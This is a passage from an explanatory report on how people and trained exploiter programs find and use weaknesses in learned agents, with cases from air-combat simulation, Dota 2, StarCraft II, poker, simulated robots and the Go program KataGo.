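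Learned agents can also help pilots train without acting as opponents. Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fly loops, barrel rolls and other aerobatic manoeuvres for a future pilot-training module at Turkish Aerospace. Some agents copied manoeuvres test pilots had flown in a simulator, while others followed idealised versions built from mathematical descriptions. The agents that followed idealised versions flew more smoothly, which made them seem less human. Cilan and colleagues write that the agents can match the quality of a professional pilot and that test pilots helped evaluate them. However, they give no pilot ratings and did not test whether trainees learn the manoeuvres better with the agents' help.

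## Whether agents read intentions or react to the present state

After losing to ALPHA, Gene Lee told Reilly that it "seemed to be aware of my intentions" and that it reacted instantly when he changed course or launched a missile. An agent could give that impression by reacting very quickly to what the opponent is doing now, by predicting what the opponent will do next, or by adapting, that is, learning one opponent's habits during a fight or over several fights.

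How a pilot can exploit an agent depends on whether it reacts to the present state or predicts the pilot's intentions. If it only reacts, the pilot can trigger the reaction at will. A pilot can mislead an agent that predicts by starting one manoeuvre and finishing another. A trick may stop working against an adaptive agent after a few repetitions, but a patient pilot can teach the agent a false pattern.

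### Telling reaction, prediction and adaptation apart

An engagement cue is an observable sign of what an opponent is doing or about to do, such as a turn, a closing range or a missile launch. Reaction, prediction and adaptation all rely on cues and can look the same in a single fight, partly because the present state contains information about the future. An aircraft turning at 10 degrees per second will turn another 30 degrees in three seconds if it holds that rate. An agent that observes the turn rate can aim ahead of the aircraft without inferring its pilot's intentions.

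Experiments could separate the three.

| Question | Experiment | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent only react? | Present the same situation after two different histories | It acts the same way both times |
| Does it predict? | Have the opponent always dive a few seconds after a certain turn | It responds to the dive before the dive begins |
| Does it adapt? | Repeat one habit over many fights, then erase the agent's record of them | It does worse without the record |

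The prediction experiment tests only an agent's behaviour, so an agent with no separate predictor could pass it if its training opponents had the same habit. ALPHA's and Falco's developers do not appear to have published experiments like these, so the best evidence about both agents is how they were built.

### How ALPHA turned cues into a measure of danger

ALPHA's design explains much of what Lee noticed. Ernest, Cohen and colleagues describe two fuzzy systems that run in sequence to give each of ALPHA's aircraft a "defensiveness" score, from 0 to 100 per cent, against each threat.

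1. One system takes the horizontal distance between the two aircraft and both their altitudes, and works out an effective range. Altitude matters because a missile launched from high up can generally fly farther.
2. The other system combines the effective range with the threat's bearing and rate of turn, both relative to ALPHA's aircraft.

A high-flying enemy 40 kilometres away that is turning towards ALPHA could therefore count as more dangerous than a low one 30 kilometres away that is turning away. ALPHA used the score to plan evasive manoeuvres, choose angles of approach and adjust its tactics. When it could not tell which of its aircraft a missile was chasing, it used the score alone to decide which ones should evade. It also used the score to decide when an aircraft should fire a missile in self-defence.

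Because the score depends partly on turn rate, it can rise when an enemy starts turning towards one of ALPHA's aircraft, before the enemy is in a position to shoot. A pilot who has only just decided to attack could easily mistake ALPHA's response for mind-reading, especially since the program revises its plans every few milliseconds. Some of its responses to Lee's moves may also have come from his own tactical advice.

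Besides the present state, ALPHA used the recent history of some inputs and a count of the enemy's shots. It also changed its firing range after failed shots, but this adaptation was narrow because the developers chose in advance what could change. None of the inputs or branches they describe represents an opponent's plan.

A pilot could also manipulate a score built from cues. A brief turn towards one of ALPHA's aircraft should raise the score, and a large enough rise would make that aircraft fire one of its four missiles defensively. It is unclear how easily a pilot could provoke this. In one mission that Ernest, Cohen and colleagues analyse, ALPHA came under repeated attack without firing any defensive shots, so the threshold may have been fairly high.

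Falco's design leaves even less room for reading intentions. Its lead developer, Ben Bell, told Aviation Week, "We're not predicting the future state of the other plane or our own." He said that prediction is hard and that a bad model would have made the agent worse. Falco's network could still have learned that opponents in a certain position usually turn a certain way, and acted on that, but it would have learned this from its training opponents and not from watching Banger.

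### Experiments that remove the predictor

Some newer agents do have a separate predictor, and researchers can measure its value with an ablation, which removes one part of a system and compares the results. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) reports an ablation using a simulated drone that had to reach a target while avoiding five enemy drones. The drone flew at 25 metres per second and had a detection range of 2 kilometres. The enemies patrolled at 15 metres per second, had a detection range of 1.5 kilometres, and followed a fixed rule for intercepting the drone once they detected it. All six flew at a fixed altitude, so the problem was two-dimensional.

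The agent had one policy for flying to the target quickly, one for avoiding detection and one for escaping. At each step it took the action with the highest estimated advantage under any of the three. The predictor was a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. It forecast an enemy's position and heading one step ahead, based on the enemy's recent movements. The policy for avoiding detection received this forecast as an extra input.

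| Agent | Success rate | Average exposures to the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, no predictor | 64% | 1.56 |
| Three policies, no predictor | 80% | 1.15 |
| Three policies and the predictor | 88% | 0.24 |

Adding the predictor cut exposures by 79 per cent. The rise in success from 80 to 88 per cent is much weaker evidence, because Fu and Yang ran each method only 50 times. The difference is four runs, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 22. Some reported figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the experiment. A conventional planning method succeeded in 69 per cent of runs, which would be 34.5 out of 50. Fu and Yang also report exposure as a count in one place and in seconds in another.

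Calling a forecast one step ahead "intent" also overstates what the predictor does. Fu and Yang report that it was 80.2 per cent accurate but do not say how close a forecast had to be to count as correct. More importantly, the enemies followed a fixed rule, which a predictor can learn from enough examples, much as a pilot learns the habits of a scripted opponent. The experiment provides little evidence about predicting a human who changes plans halfway through a manoeuvre or flies to mislead.

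La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication under Threat*, tested prediction against an opponent that was also learning. In their game, a pursuer has to catch an evader it normally cannot see. It can ask for the evader's position, but asking reveals its own, and the evader may then shoot it. The chance of being shot is 50 per cent at a set distance, 25 per cent at twice that distance, and so on. The pursuer's predictor estimates where the evader is now and how uncertain that estimate is.

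Giving the pursuer a predictor raised its success rate from 47.2 to 62 per cent when the evader had none. The pursuer also requested the evader's position less often, in 15 per cent of time steps instead of 24. La Gatta and colleagues calculated the largest penalty per request at which the pursuer would still break even, so a higher figure means that the pursuer is doing better.

| | Evader without a predictor | Evader with a predictor |
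|---|---|---|
| Pursuer without a predictor | 31.5 | 13.1 |
| Pursuer with a predictor | 52.1 | 42.3 |

A predictor helped whichever side had it, whether or not the other side had one too. This is better evidence than a test against a fixed rule. But the two sides had learned together, so each predictor was trained against the kind of opponent it met in the test, and an unfamiliar pilot might be much harder to predict.

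Memory had an even larger effect. In tests by La Gatta and colleagues, the pursuer succeeded 11.2 per cent of the time when neither agent had memory and 88.8 per cent when only the pursuer had it. Much of what looks like reading intentions may therefore come from memory of where the opponent has been. Memory probably matters more at long distances, where the opponent may be out of sight, than it did for Falco, which always had its opponent's exact position.

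### Adapting to one opponent

The learning opponent that Teng, Tan and colleagues tested on pilots adapted by changing its policy as it fought. An agent with a frozen policy can also adapt if its observations include a record of earlier fights, because its actions change as the record grows.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) built an agent of this kind for Kuhn and Leduc poker, two small versions of the game. The agent reads every action and revealed card from its previous hands against the current opponent. They trained it against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider selection of its past versions, and hand-written players with obvious faults, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds.

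Murgoci and colleagues measured how much the agent gained from adapting by hiding the record of earlier hands and leaving everything else unchanged. The table shows average winnings per hand in big blinds, a standard unit of betting.

| Game | Opponents | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | Known from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc | New | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn | Known from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
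| Kuhn | New | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc poker, about half of the agent's winnings depended on its record, even against opponents it had never met. A similar experiment would show whether an air combat agent adapts. Researchers could let the agent fight one pilot repeatedly, then erase its record and see whether its results got worse. But the agent would have much less to learn from, because a pilot may fly only a few fights, while a poker session can last hundreds or thousands of hands.

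Almost all the opponents in Murgoci and colleagues' tests had fixed habits. One Kuhn player switched between two styles every 50 hands, but on a timetable and not to mislead the agent. The agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, but an opponent trained to manipulate the agent's record might do much better.

### Teaching an agent a false pattern

An agent that adapts has to depart from equilibrium play, which makes it exploitable. McCracken and Bowling (2004) point out in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that an opponent who knows how the agent learns can work out the agent's next move. For example, if an agent playing rock-paper-scissors always counters the opponent's most common move, and that move has been rock, the agent will play paper and the opponent can win with scissors.

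A more patient opponent can create the pattern on purpose. Game theorists call this the problem of being taught and exploited. A pilot might turn right after the first pass in five practice fights, accept the defeats, and turn left in the fight that counts. This is especially tempting in a simulator, where losing has no consequences.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe opponent exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. McCracken and Bowling's version lets the agent's expected payoff fall at most ε below that value.

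Suppose ε is 0.2 and a rock-paper-scissors agent expects its opponent to play rock. Starting from an equal chance of each move, the agent can shift a probability of 0.2 from scissors to paper, so that it plays rock 33 per cent of the time, paper 53 per cent and scissors 13 per cent. If the opponent does play rock, the agent wins an average of 0.4 points per game. If the opponent plays paper or scissors instead, the agent loses an average of 0.2. An agent that always played paper would win 1 point against rock but lose 1 against scissors.

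McCracken and Bowling then adjust the limit after every game:

new ε = old ε + allowance + (expected payoff against the opponent's move − value of the game).

The limit on the agent's risk rises when it does well and falls when it does badly. The allowance is small and shrinks over time. In rock-paper-scissors it is 1/t for game t. Over 1,000 games the allowances total about 7.5 points, which is also the most the agent can lose in expectation, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who gives up 50 points to teach a false pattern can win back those 50 points and at most about 7.5 more.

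McCracken and Bowling tested the method on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. It significantly improved the scores of 15 and did not significantly harm any. Playing at random, which is the equilibrium policy, came only 20th out of 25 in the original competition, so never exploiting opponents was a real disadvantage.

This guarantee covers a long series, and an aircraft shot down in its first real fight cannot recover its losses later. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) instead limits, for every hand of poker, how much the best possible opponent could win against the agent. The agent models its opponent and uses the model to propose a new strategy, which it checks against the limit before playing and rejects if it exceeds it. A false model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but cannot make it exceed the limit. In Leduc poker, the method won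 6.2 times as much as a more cautious one that switched strategy only after strong evidence that doing so would increase its winnings.

These methods are hard to apply to air combat. Li and Huang's agent needs an exact best response to each proposed strategy, which is practical only in small games. Jeary and Turrini note that the usual methods also rely on a known equilibrium, and suggest using the worst-case payoff of the agent's own approximate strategy as the safe value instead. But that payoff is also unknown for an air combat agent, because a search for exploits may miss the worst one.

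An opponent cannot use earlier fights to mislead an agent that keeps no record of them, but the agent also cannot learn from the times it was fooled.

### Feints and forcing shots

Two enemies can exploit an agent that turns directly away whenever an enemy within 40 kilometres fires a missile at it. If one enemy is 38 kilometres to its north and the other is waiting 35 kilometres to its south, the northern enemy can make it turn south by firing a single missile. Flying at 300 metres per second, the agent comes within 30 kilometres of the southern enemy after 17 seconds, close enough for a dangerous shot. The enemies can do the same in the next fight.

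Whether the agent made a mistake depends on how dangerous the northern missile was. Suppose turning south carried a 40 per cent risk of being shot down. If the missile had a 10 per cent chance of hitting an aircraft that ignored it, the shot was a feint and the agent should have flown on. If the chance was 80 per cent, the agent was right to turn away, even though it turned into danger. A forcing shot like this works even when the target understands its purpose.

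ALPHA's pincer attack, with two fighters closing in from opposite sides, opened with a shot meant only to make the opponents turn away. According to Ernest, Cohen and colleagues, firing too early would let the opponents choose a different escape route, while waiting too long would bring ALPHA's aircraft too close to the opponents' longer-range missiles to withdraw safely. At the right distance, the opponents had to turn away or be hit.

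A pilot who recognised the plan at that point would still have had to turn. The better defence was to keep ALPHA's aircraft from getting onto both flanks, which requires predicting several moves ahead. The tactic shows that ALPHA could exploit an opponent's predictable response. It is weaker evidence that ALPHA itself predicted the response, because people had helped design its tactics.

An agent can also learn to steer an opponent through training alone. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes an agent trained against a scripted opponent with a height-protection rule, which stops an aircraft from flying too low. The agent learned to use this rule to defeat the opponent. The researchers then tested it against eight versions of the script, with the height protection and two other behaviours switched on or off. The agent came out ahead against all eight,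 but by much less against some, and the height protection made the most difference. Its skill therefore depended partly on how its training opponent was scripted.

Software that tries to recognise intentions can also be deceived. *Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information* warns that enemies often make movements that suggest a false intention. It therefore checks the apparent intention against a score that combines the enemy's movements with the tactical situation and the pilot's preferences and motivation. That makes a feint harder, because the pilot has to fake more than a turn. But the score uses fixed thresholds to decide whether the enemy will attack, escape or do neither, and a pilot who discovered roughly where they lay could try to produce a misleading score.

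## Long series against skilled players in other games

The F-16 pilot who lost to Falco fought it only five times, and he changed his tactics in the last fight. Skilled players of other games have had much longer to look for weaknesses in learned agents. The best-documented matches date from 2017 to 2019, so the agents are old, but the records show how people search for flaws in an opponent that usually beats them.

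| Agent | Game | Human opponents | Result | Did the agent change during the series? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, January 2017 | Two-player poker | 4 professionals, 120,000 hands | Beat all four | Yes, overnight |
| Early AlphaStar, December 2018 and January 2019 | StarCraft II | 2 professionals, 11 games | 10–1 | Yes, a new version played the last game |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Dota 2 | 3,193 public teams, 7,257 games | 7,215–42 | No |
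| Final AlphaStar, 2019 | StarCraft II | Online players who were not told they faced it, 90 games | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | No |

### Thousands of teams against OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. A game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five controlled all five characters on its side with copies of one neural network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training by self-play, with 80 per cent of games against the latest policy and 20 per cent against older ones. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a restricted version with 17 of the 117 characters.

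From 18 to 21 April, Berner and colleagues let anyone on the internet play against the agent in an event called Arena. They did not think one match proved that it could cope with everything people might try, and they wanted to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, so every team played the same version.

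OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of its Arena games. In 3,140 of its 7,215 wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play began. Without those games, its record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0 per cent. Although the agent played thousands of games, most teams played very few, with an average of 2.3 per team.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, about six hours into the event. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. By then players were comparing notes on Reddit and Discord. Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Niklas Högström: "The bots are locked. They are not learning, but we humans are."

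Högström's game showed players two apparent weaknesses in the agent. It never destroyed its own damaged towers to deny the enemy the reward for them, and it coped badly with split-pushing, in which a team attacks along several routes at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Vice that the winning teams used every weakness they could find, built up their resources gradually and never gave the agent a fair fight. He said some of the weaknesses came from the few parts of the agent that people had scripted, including the order in which characters bought their equipment.

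Split-pushing probably worked because it avoided large group battles, which the agent was best at and, according to Berner and colleagues, relied on heavily. When a team spreads its attacks, the agent has fewer chances to bring all five characters into one fight.

One team won ten games, almost a quarter of all the human wins, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes the ten wins as a streak and says the team split-pushed throughout. The usual calculation for ten straight wins gives a lower bound of 74 per cent on the team's chance of winning each game. That bound is somewhat too high, because this was the best streak among thousands of teams. But luck cannot plausibly explain ten wins in a row against an agent that lost fewer than one game in a hundred,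 so the team had found an exploit it could repeat.

Few others could exploit the agent's weak defence against split-pushing, and knowing about it evidently did not make a team good at split-pushing. When Vice published its report, the agent's record was 1,923–9, so people had won 0.47 per cent of games. They won 33 of the remaining 5,325 games, or 0.62 per cent. Although players had shared what they knew, this small rise could be due to chance. The 115 players who beat the agent had an average rating far above that of ordinary players, and most belonged to the game's top rank.

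Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against human-programmed bots. He was judging his own company's agent, but the figures support his conclusion and are some of the best evidence that a learned agent can be harder to exploit than a script. A scripted opponent with a flaw like the toy agent's flare would have lost to ordinary players as soon as someone posted the trick.

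After Arena, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five. Rerun was not trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five, but it won over 98 per cent of its games against the final version. OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

### AlphaStar's response to a small raid

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player runs an economy, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The game has three races, and TLO did not play his usual one. In January 2019, MaNa played AlphaStar once more on a live broadcast and won.

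His method was to fly a couple of units into the middle of AlphaStar's base while its much larger army was marching towards his. AlphaStar turned the whole army back, although The Escapist judged that the units were no serious threat and that AlphaStar could have ignored them and won.

A commenter in the players' forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* said AlphaStar's problem was that it had answered the flying transport "perfectly consistently". MaNa could see the response as it happened and use it again in the same game. A pilot would exploit the toy agent's flare in the same way, except that nobody had written the rule MaNa discovered.

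MaNa's earlier defeats may have helped him. The Escapist reports that AlphaStar had also tended to keep its army together in its previous matches, and that MaNa had noticed. But the agent in the sixth game was new. The earlier versions could see the whole map at once, while this one had to move a camera as a person does, and it had trained for about a week, according to Jeffrey in *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II*. It may therefore have been weaker. One win is also too few to show how often the trick would have worked.

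DeepMind then trained the final AlphaStar for 44 days in a league. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe three main agents, one for each race, and nine exploiters. Three exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and the other six looked for strategies that nothing in the league could beat. When an exploiter succeeded, a frozen copy of it joined the league, and the main agents had to learn to counter it.

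The main agents also met difficult opponents more often. The chance of choosing a particular past opponent was proportional to

(1 − win rate against that opponent)^p,

where p is a positive number that the designers choose. If p is 2, an agent that beats one opponent 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent of the time meets the second 25 times as often. Training against all opponents equally would let an agent neglect a rare strategy that beats it.

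Vinyals and colleagues entered frozen copies of AlphaStar on the game's public online system. The final version played 30 games with each race and reached Grandmaster, the highest level. They hid its identity behind several anonymous accounts, and had stopped testing an intermediate version after 50 games because its anonymity was compromised. Anonymity gave a cleaner measure of ordinary strength, but it also made exploits harder to find, because players who did not know they were facing the same opponent again had no reason to test a weakness they suspected from an earlier game. Vinyals and colleagues say that the games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. MaNa's win is therefore better evidence about exploitation than the 90 later games, although it was against an earlier and probably weaker agent.

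### How Libratus repaired its strategy overnight

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em is a form of poker in which players may bet any amount they have. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus to play it close to equilibrium. The full game is far too large to work through, so the program computes a strategy, called the blueprint, for a simplified game with a limited number of bet sizes.

In the last two of the four betting rounds, Libratus worked out a fresh response to the exact amount its opponent had bet. In the first two it usually rounded the bet to the nearest size in the blueprint. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm. Treating $150 as $100 can be costly, as a toy example shows. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and the opponent may be bluffing. To make bluffs break even, a player should call a bet of $100 half the time:

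share of bets to call = pot / (pot + bet) = 100 / 200 = 50%.

When an opponent bets $150 into a $100 pot, a program should call 100/250, or 40 per cent, of the time. A program that rounds the bet down to $100 calls half the time instead. An opponent with an unbeatable hand then wins an average of $75 from the bet rather than $60, and can collect the extra $15 whenever such a hand comes up.

Human professionals are good at finding bet sizes missing from the blueprint, and Brown and Sandholm used this to improve the program. Each day of the match, Libratus recorded the bet sizes its four opponents used in the first betting round and gave priority to those that were common and far from any size in the blueprint. Overnight it computed near-equilibrium responses to these bets, and in the morning it added those that were ready. For example, if a professional had profited from a $150 bet because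 Libratus rounded it to another size, the program might respond to the exact size the next day.

Libratus mostly did not try to model the professionals and exploit their mistakes, because doing so would have made it exploitable too. It used their bets to choose which parts of its strategy to repair, but computed the repairs from the game itself. A player who used an odd bet size all day to mislead the program would therefore mostly have helped it find a sound response to that size. One riskier kind of repair assumed that the opponent would keep using the new size, and Libratus used it only against opponents who did so most of the time.

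When the program began its detailed calculation for a hand, it also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8 per cent, so the professionals had to keep adapting to slightly different bets.

Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand and beat each of the four professionals. It did not play a second match without the overnight repairs, so how much they contributed to this result is unknown. The match does show that a strong program can improve while skilled people are attacking it. OpenAI Five could not do this at Arena, where an exploit that worked on the first day still worked on the last.

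Brown and Sandholm also warn that removing actions the blueprint rarely chose tends to improve results against opponents that do not adapt, but makes the program more predictable and so easier for an adaptive opponent to exploit. A developer who tested only against fixed programs could keep such a change without noticing the harm.

### People and trained exploiters against the same agents

Researchers in two later projects tested their agents against both people and trained exploiters. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used the official tournament format of Pokémon, in which each player brings a team of six creatures, chooses four for the battle and controls two at a time. Both players choose their moves simultaneously.

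The strongest agent first learned to imitate human play from game records and then trained against its own past versions, using a single fixed team. It won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. The players found it very strong at first but noticed that it played worse in certain situations. After enough games in a row, strong players could adapt and beat it.

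Angliss and colleagues also froze this agent and three others, which had trained with 3, 10 and 30 teams, and trained an exploiter against each. All four exploiters reached a win rate of about 100 per cent within 3 million training steps. The exploiters started from a policy that imitated human players, because exploiters can have trouble when they start from random play.

The agent that won 5–0 against an intermediate player was also about as exploitable as an agent can be. The human results also suggest that it was exploitable, but they are much less precise because Angliss and colleagues do not say how many games the strong players needed or how often they won afterwards.

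Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, ran a similar comparison in Street Fighter II, a one-on-one fighting game. They trained agents with several methods, froze the best agent from each, and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Each method produced one agent for the left side of the screen and one for the right.

| How the agent trained | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) | Agent's Elo rating (left / right) |
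|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent only | 99% / 99% | Not reported |
| Against another learning agent | 96% / 91% | 1082 / 1164 |
| Against another agent learning at a different speed | 96% / 90% | 1080 / 919 |
| Against all past versions (fictitious self-play) | 100% / 95% | 1079 / 1150 |
| Against a weighted population (PSRO) | 97% / 88% | 1262 / 1517 |
| In a league with exploiters | 94% / 94% | 1682 / 1503 |

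Li and colleagues conclude that training against other learning agents, as in the league and PSRO, improves robustness, but the gain is small. Even the most robust agent lost 88 per cent of its games against its exploiter. The table also gives little reason to attribute the gain to populations, since agents that trained against a single learning partner did about as well. The league agent on the left had an Elo rating 600 points higher than the agent from the simplest two-agent method, yet its exploiter won almost as often as that agent's exploiter did.

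The game's built-in scripted opponent did surprisingly well, rating 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, where it outranked every learned agent. Learned agents are therefore not necessarily stronger than scripts, even after hundreds of millions of training steps.

People could also beat the agents. The agents behaved sensibly in some ways, such as defending when a person attacked, but a player who stayed in a defensive posture and used well-timed low kicks still won "rather consistently". Li and colleagues do not report the number of games or the players' skill, so this result is only rough. It matters because the tactic took little more than patience and timing, whereas exploiting OpenAI Five's weakness took an expert team.

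### What helps people find an exploit

In these games, players tried something, noticed that the agent responded poorly, and tried it again to see whether it would respond the same way. Several conditions made this easier.

The most obvious factor is the number of games played. GamesBeat gives a win rate of 24 per cent for the Arena teams that won at least once. Those 29 teams had 42 wins between them, which would mean about 175 games, or six per team, compared with 2.3 for the average team. Practice may have helped, but better teams were probably also more willing to keep playing, and every extra game was another chance to win.

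Players also need to see how the agent responds to their tactics. MaNa could watch the agent's army turn round within seconds of his raid. In poker, the luck of the cards obscures whether a new tactic works. Each professional played about 1,500 hands a day against Libratus, too few for a day's winnings to show much about whether an unusual bet was working.

When a player shares an exploit, others can build on it without having to find it themselves, but it helps only those who can carry it out. The Arena players built on each other's exploits within hours, and Go players later learned one that a computer search had found.

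All of this is more useful against a frozen agent, but players also have to know they are facing the same agent, as the anonymous AlphaStar games show. None of these matches varied one condition while holding the others fixed, so they don't show how much each condition contributed.

### What carries over to air combat

The biggest difference from a dogfight is how much a player loses when an experiment fails. A Dota 2 team can try an odd attack, lose a character and continue the game. A poker player who tests an unusual bet usually loses a small part of a large stake. In a dogfight, a bad turn can end the engagement, and Falco's first four fights were over almost at once.

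In a simulator, however, the pilot can start again at once. At the pace of Banger's match with Falco, ignoring breaks, a pilot could fly more than 20 fights in the time of one Dota 2 game. A pilot who loses every fight at the first pass will learn a lot, but only about that pass. To explore the later stages of a fight, the pilot would first need a way to survive, or an exercise that starts later in the fight.

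Some exploits may also require more precision than a person has. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, only slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds Berner and colleagues give for people, and the opponents who beat it did so mainly through strategy. Falco's advantage came partly from its very precise aim. A pilot might know which manoeuvre would beat Falco but be unable to fly accurately enough to perform it.

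The conditions at Arena are the closest to those a training opponent would face. Trainees would fight the same frozen agent for months, talk to one another and watch recordings of their fights. If the agent has a flaw that trainees can exploit, one of them will probably find it and the rest of the squadron will hear about it. An air force could retrain the agent between courses, but someone would then have to search it for flaws again, as with ALPHA.

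In a real war, a pilot who tests a theory and gets it wrong may not come back to report it. Other pilots could still learn from radar recordings and what surviving wingmen saw. If many aircraft carried the same frozen policy, they would all share any flaw discovered in one of them.

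## Computer searches for exploits in strong agents

An exploiter is an agent trained only to beat one frozen agent. It can play millions of games in search of an exploit, far more than people can, and its win rate gives a lower bound on the frozen agent's exploitability. Researchers call the exploiter an adversarial policy and the frozen agent its victim.

### Simulated robots

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of attack using pairs of simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The frozen agents had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. The exploiters trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The exploiters could see what the frozen agent did but had no access to its network.

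The ordinary blocker, which had trained alongside the runner, won 47 per cent of games. The exploiter won 86 per cent. It lay on the ground in a contorted position throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value. The runner then beat the exploiter 99 per cent of the time, although it did worse against the ordinary blocker. The exploiter had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. ALPHA's developers had worried that pilots might fly strangely to confuse their agent, and this experiment shows that some strange behaviour can defeat a learned agent.

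The exploiters did less well in a sumo game in which a robot lost as soon as it fell. They could not lie down without losing, so they knelt in the middle of the ring. One frozen wrestler fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle the kneeling exploiter. Against two others, however, the exploiters won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, a smaller share than ordinary opponents won. Rules that penalise odd behaviour can leave an exploiter with fewer options.

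Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it against the exploiter, which cut the exploiter's win rate to about 10 per cent. But a runner trained only against the exploiter lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both lost to the ordinary blocker 57 per cent of the time, up from just under half. New exploiters then beat both retrained runners, by lying flat and tripping them up, at least as often as the original exploiter had beaten the original runner.

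### Training an exploiter against KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their flaws might have come from a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. Visits are roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players without any search, and is far stronger than any human with 4,096 visits.

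The exploiter started from random play, which can leave it with no wins to learn from, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an old, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they switched its opponent to a newer version or one that searched more.

The exploiter also looked ahead. A Go program normally plans as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does, but the exploiter used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore plan traps that would work on KataGo even if a person would easily avoid them.

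The earliest successful exploiter won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with about 0.1 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the exploiter won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, this exploiter lost every game.

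The researchers repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo and got a different exploiter, which did not need the passing trick. It also beat the unpatched version, even when KataGo searched for a long time.

| KataGo's search before each move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

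More search helped KataGo, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, each at the last point where it could have won. Given a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is usually excellent at judging which groups are in danger, but it often misjudges groups that form a closed ring.

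The exploiter takes advantage of this in three steps:

1. It places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. It slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, often while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 per cent before the tenth move. The exploiter started its small group at move 20 and spent more than 100 moves surrounding KataGo's ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

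The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues changed one stone to break a ring without changing which groups were safe or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

Closed rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo's training games probably contained few of them. KataGo also learned by self-play, so its training opponents probably made the same mistake and seldom exploited it.

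### From the exploiter to human players

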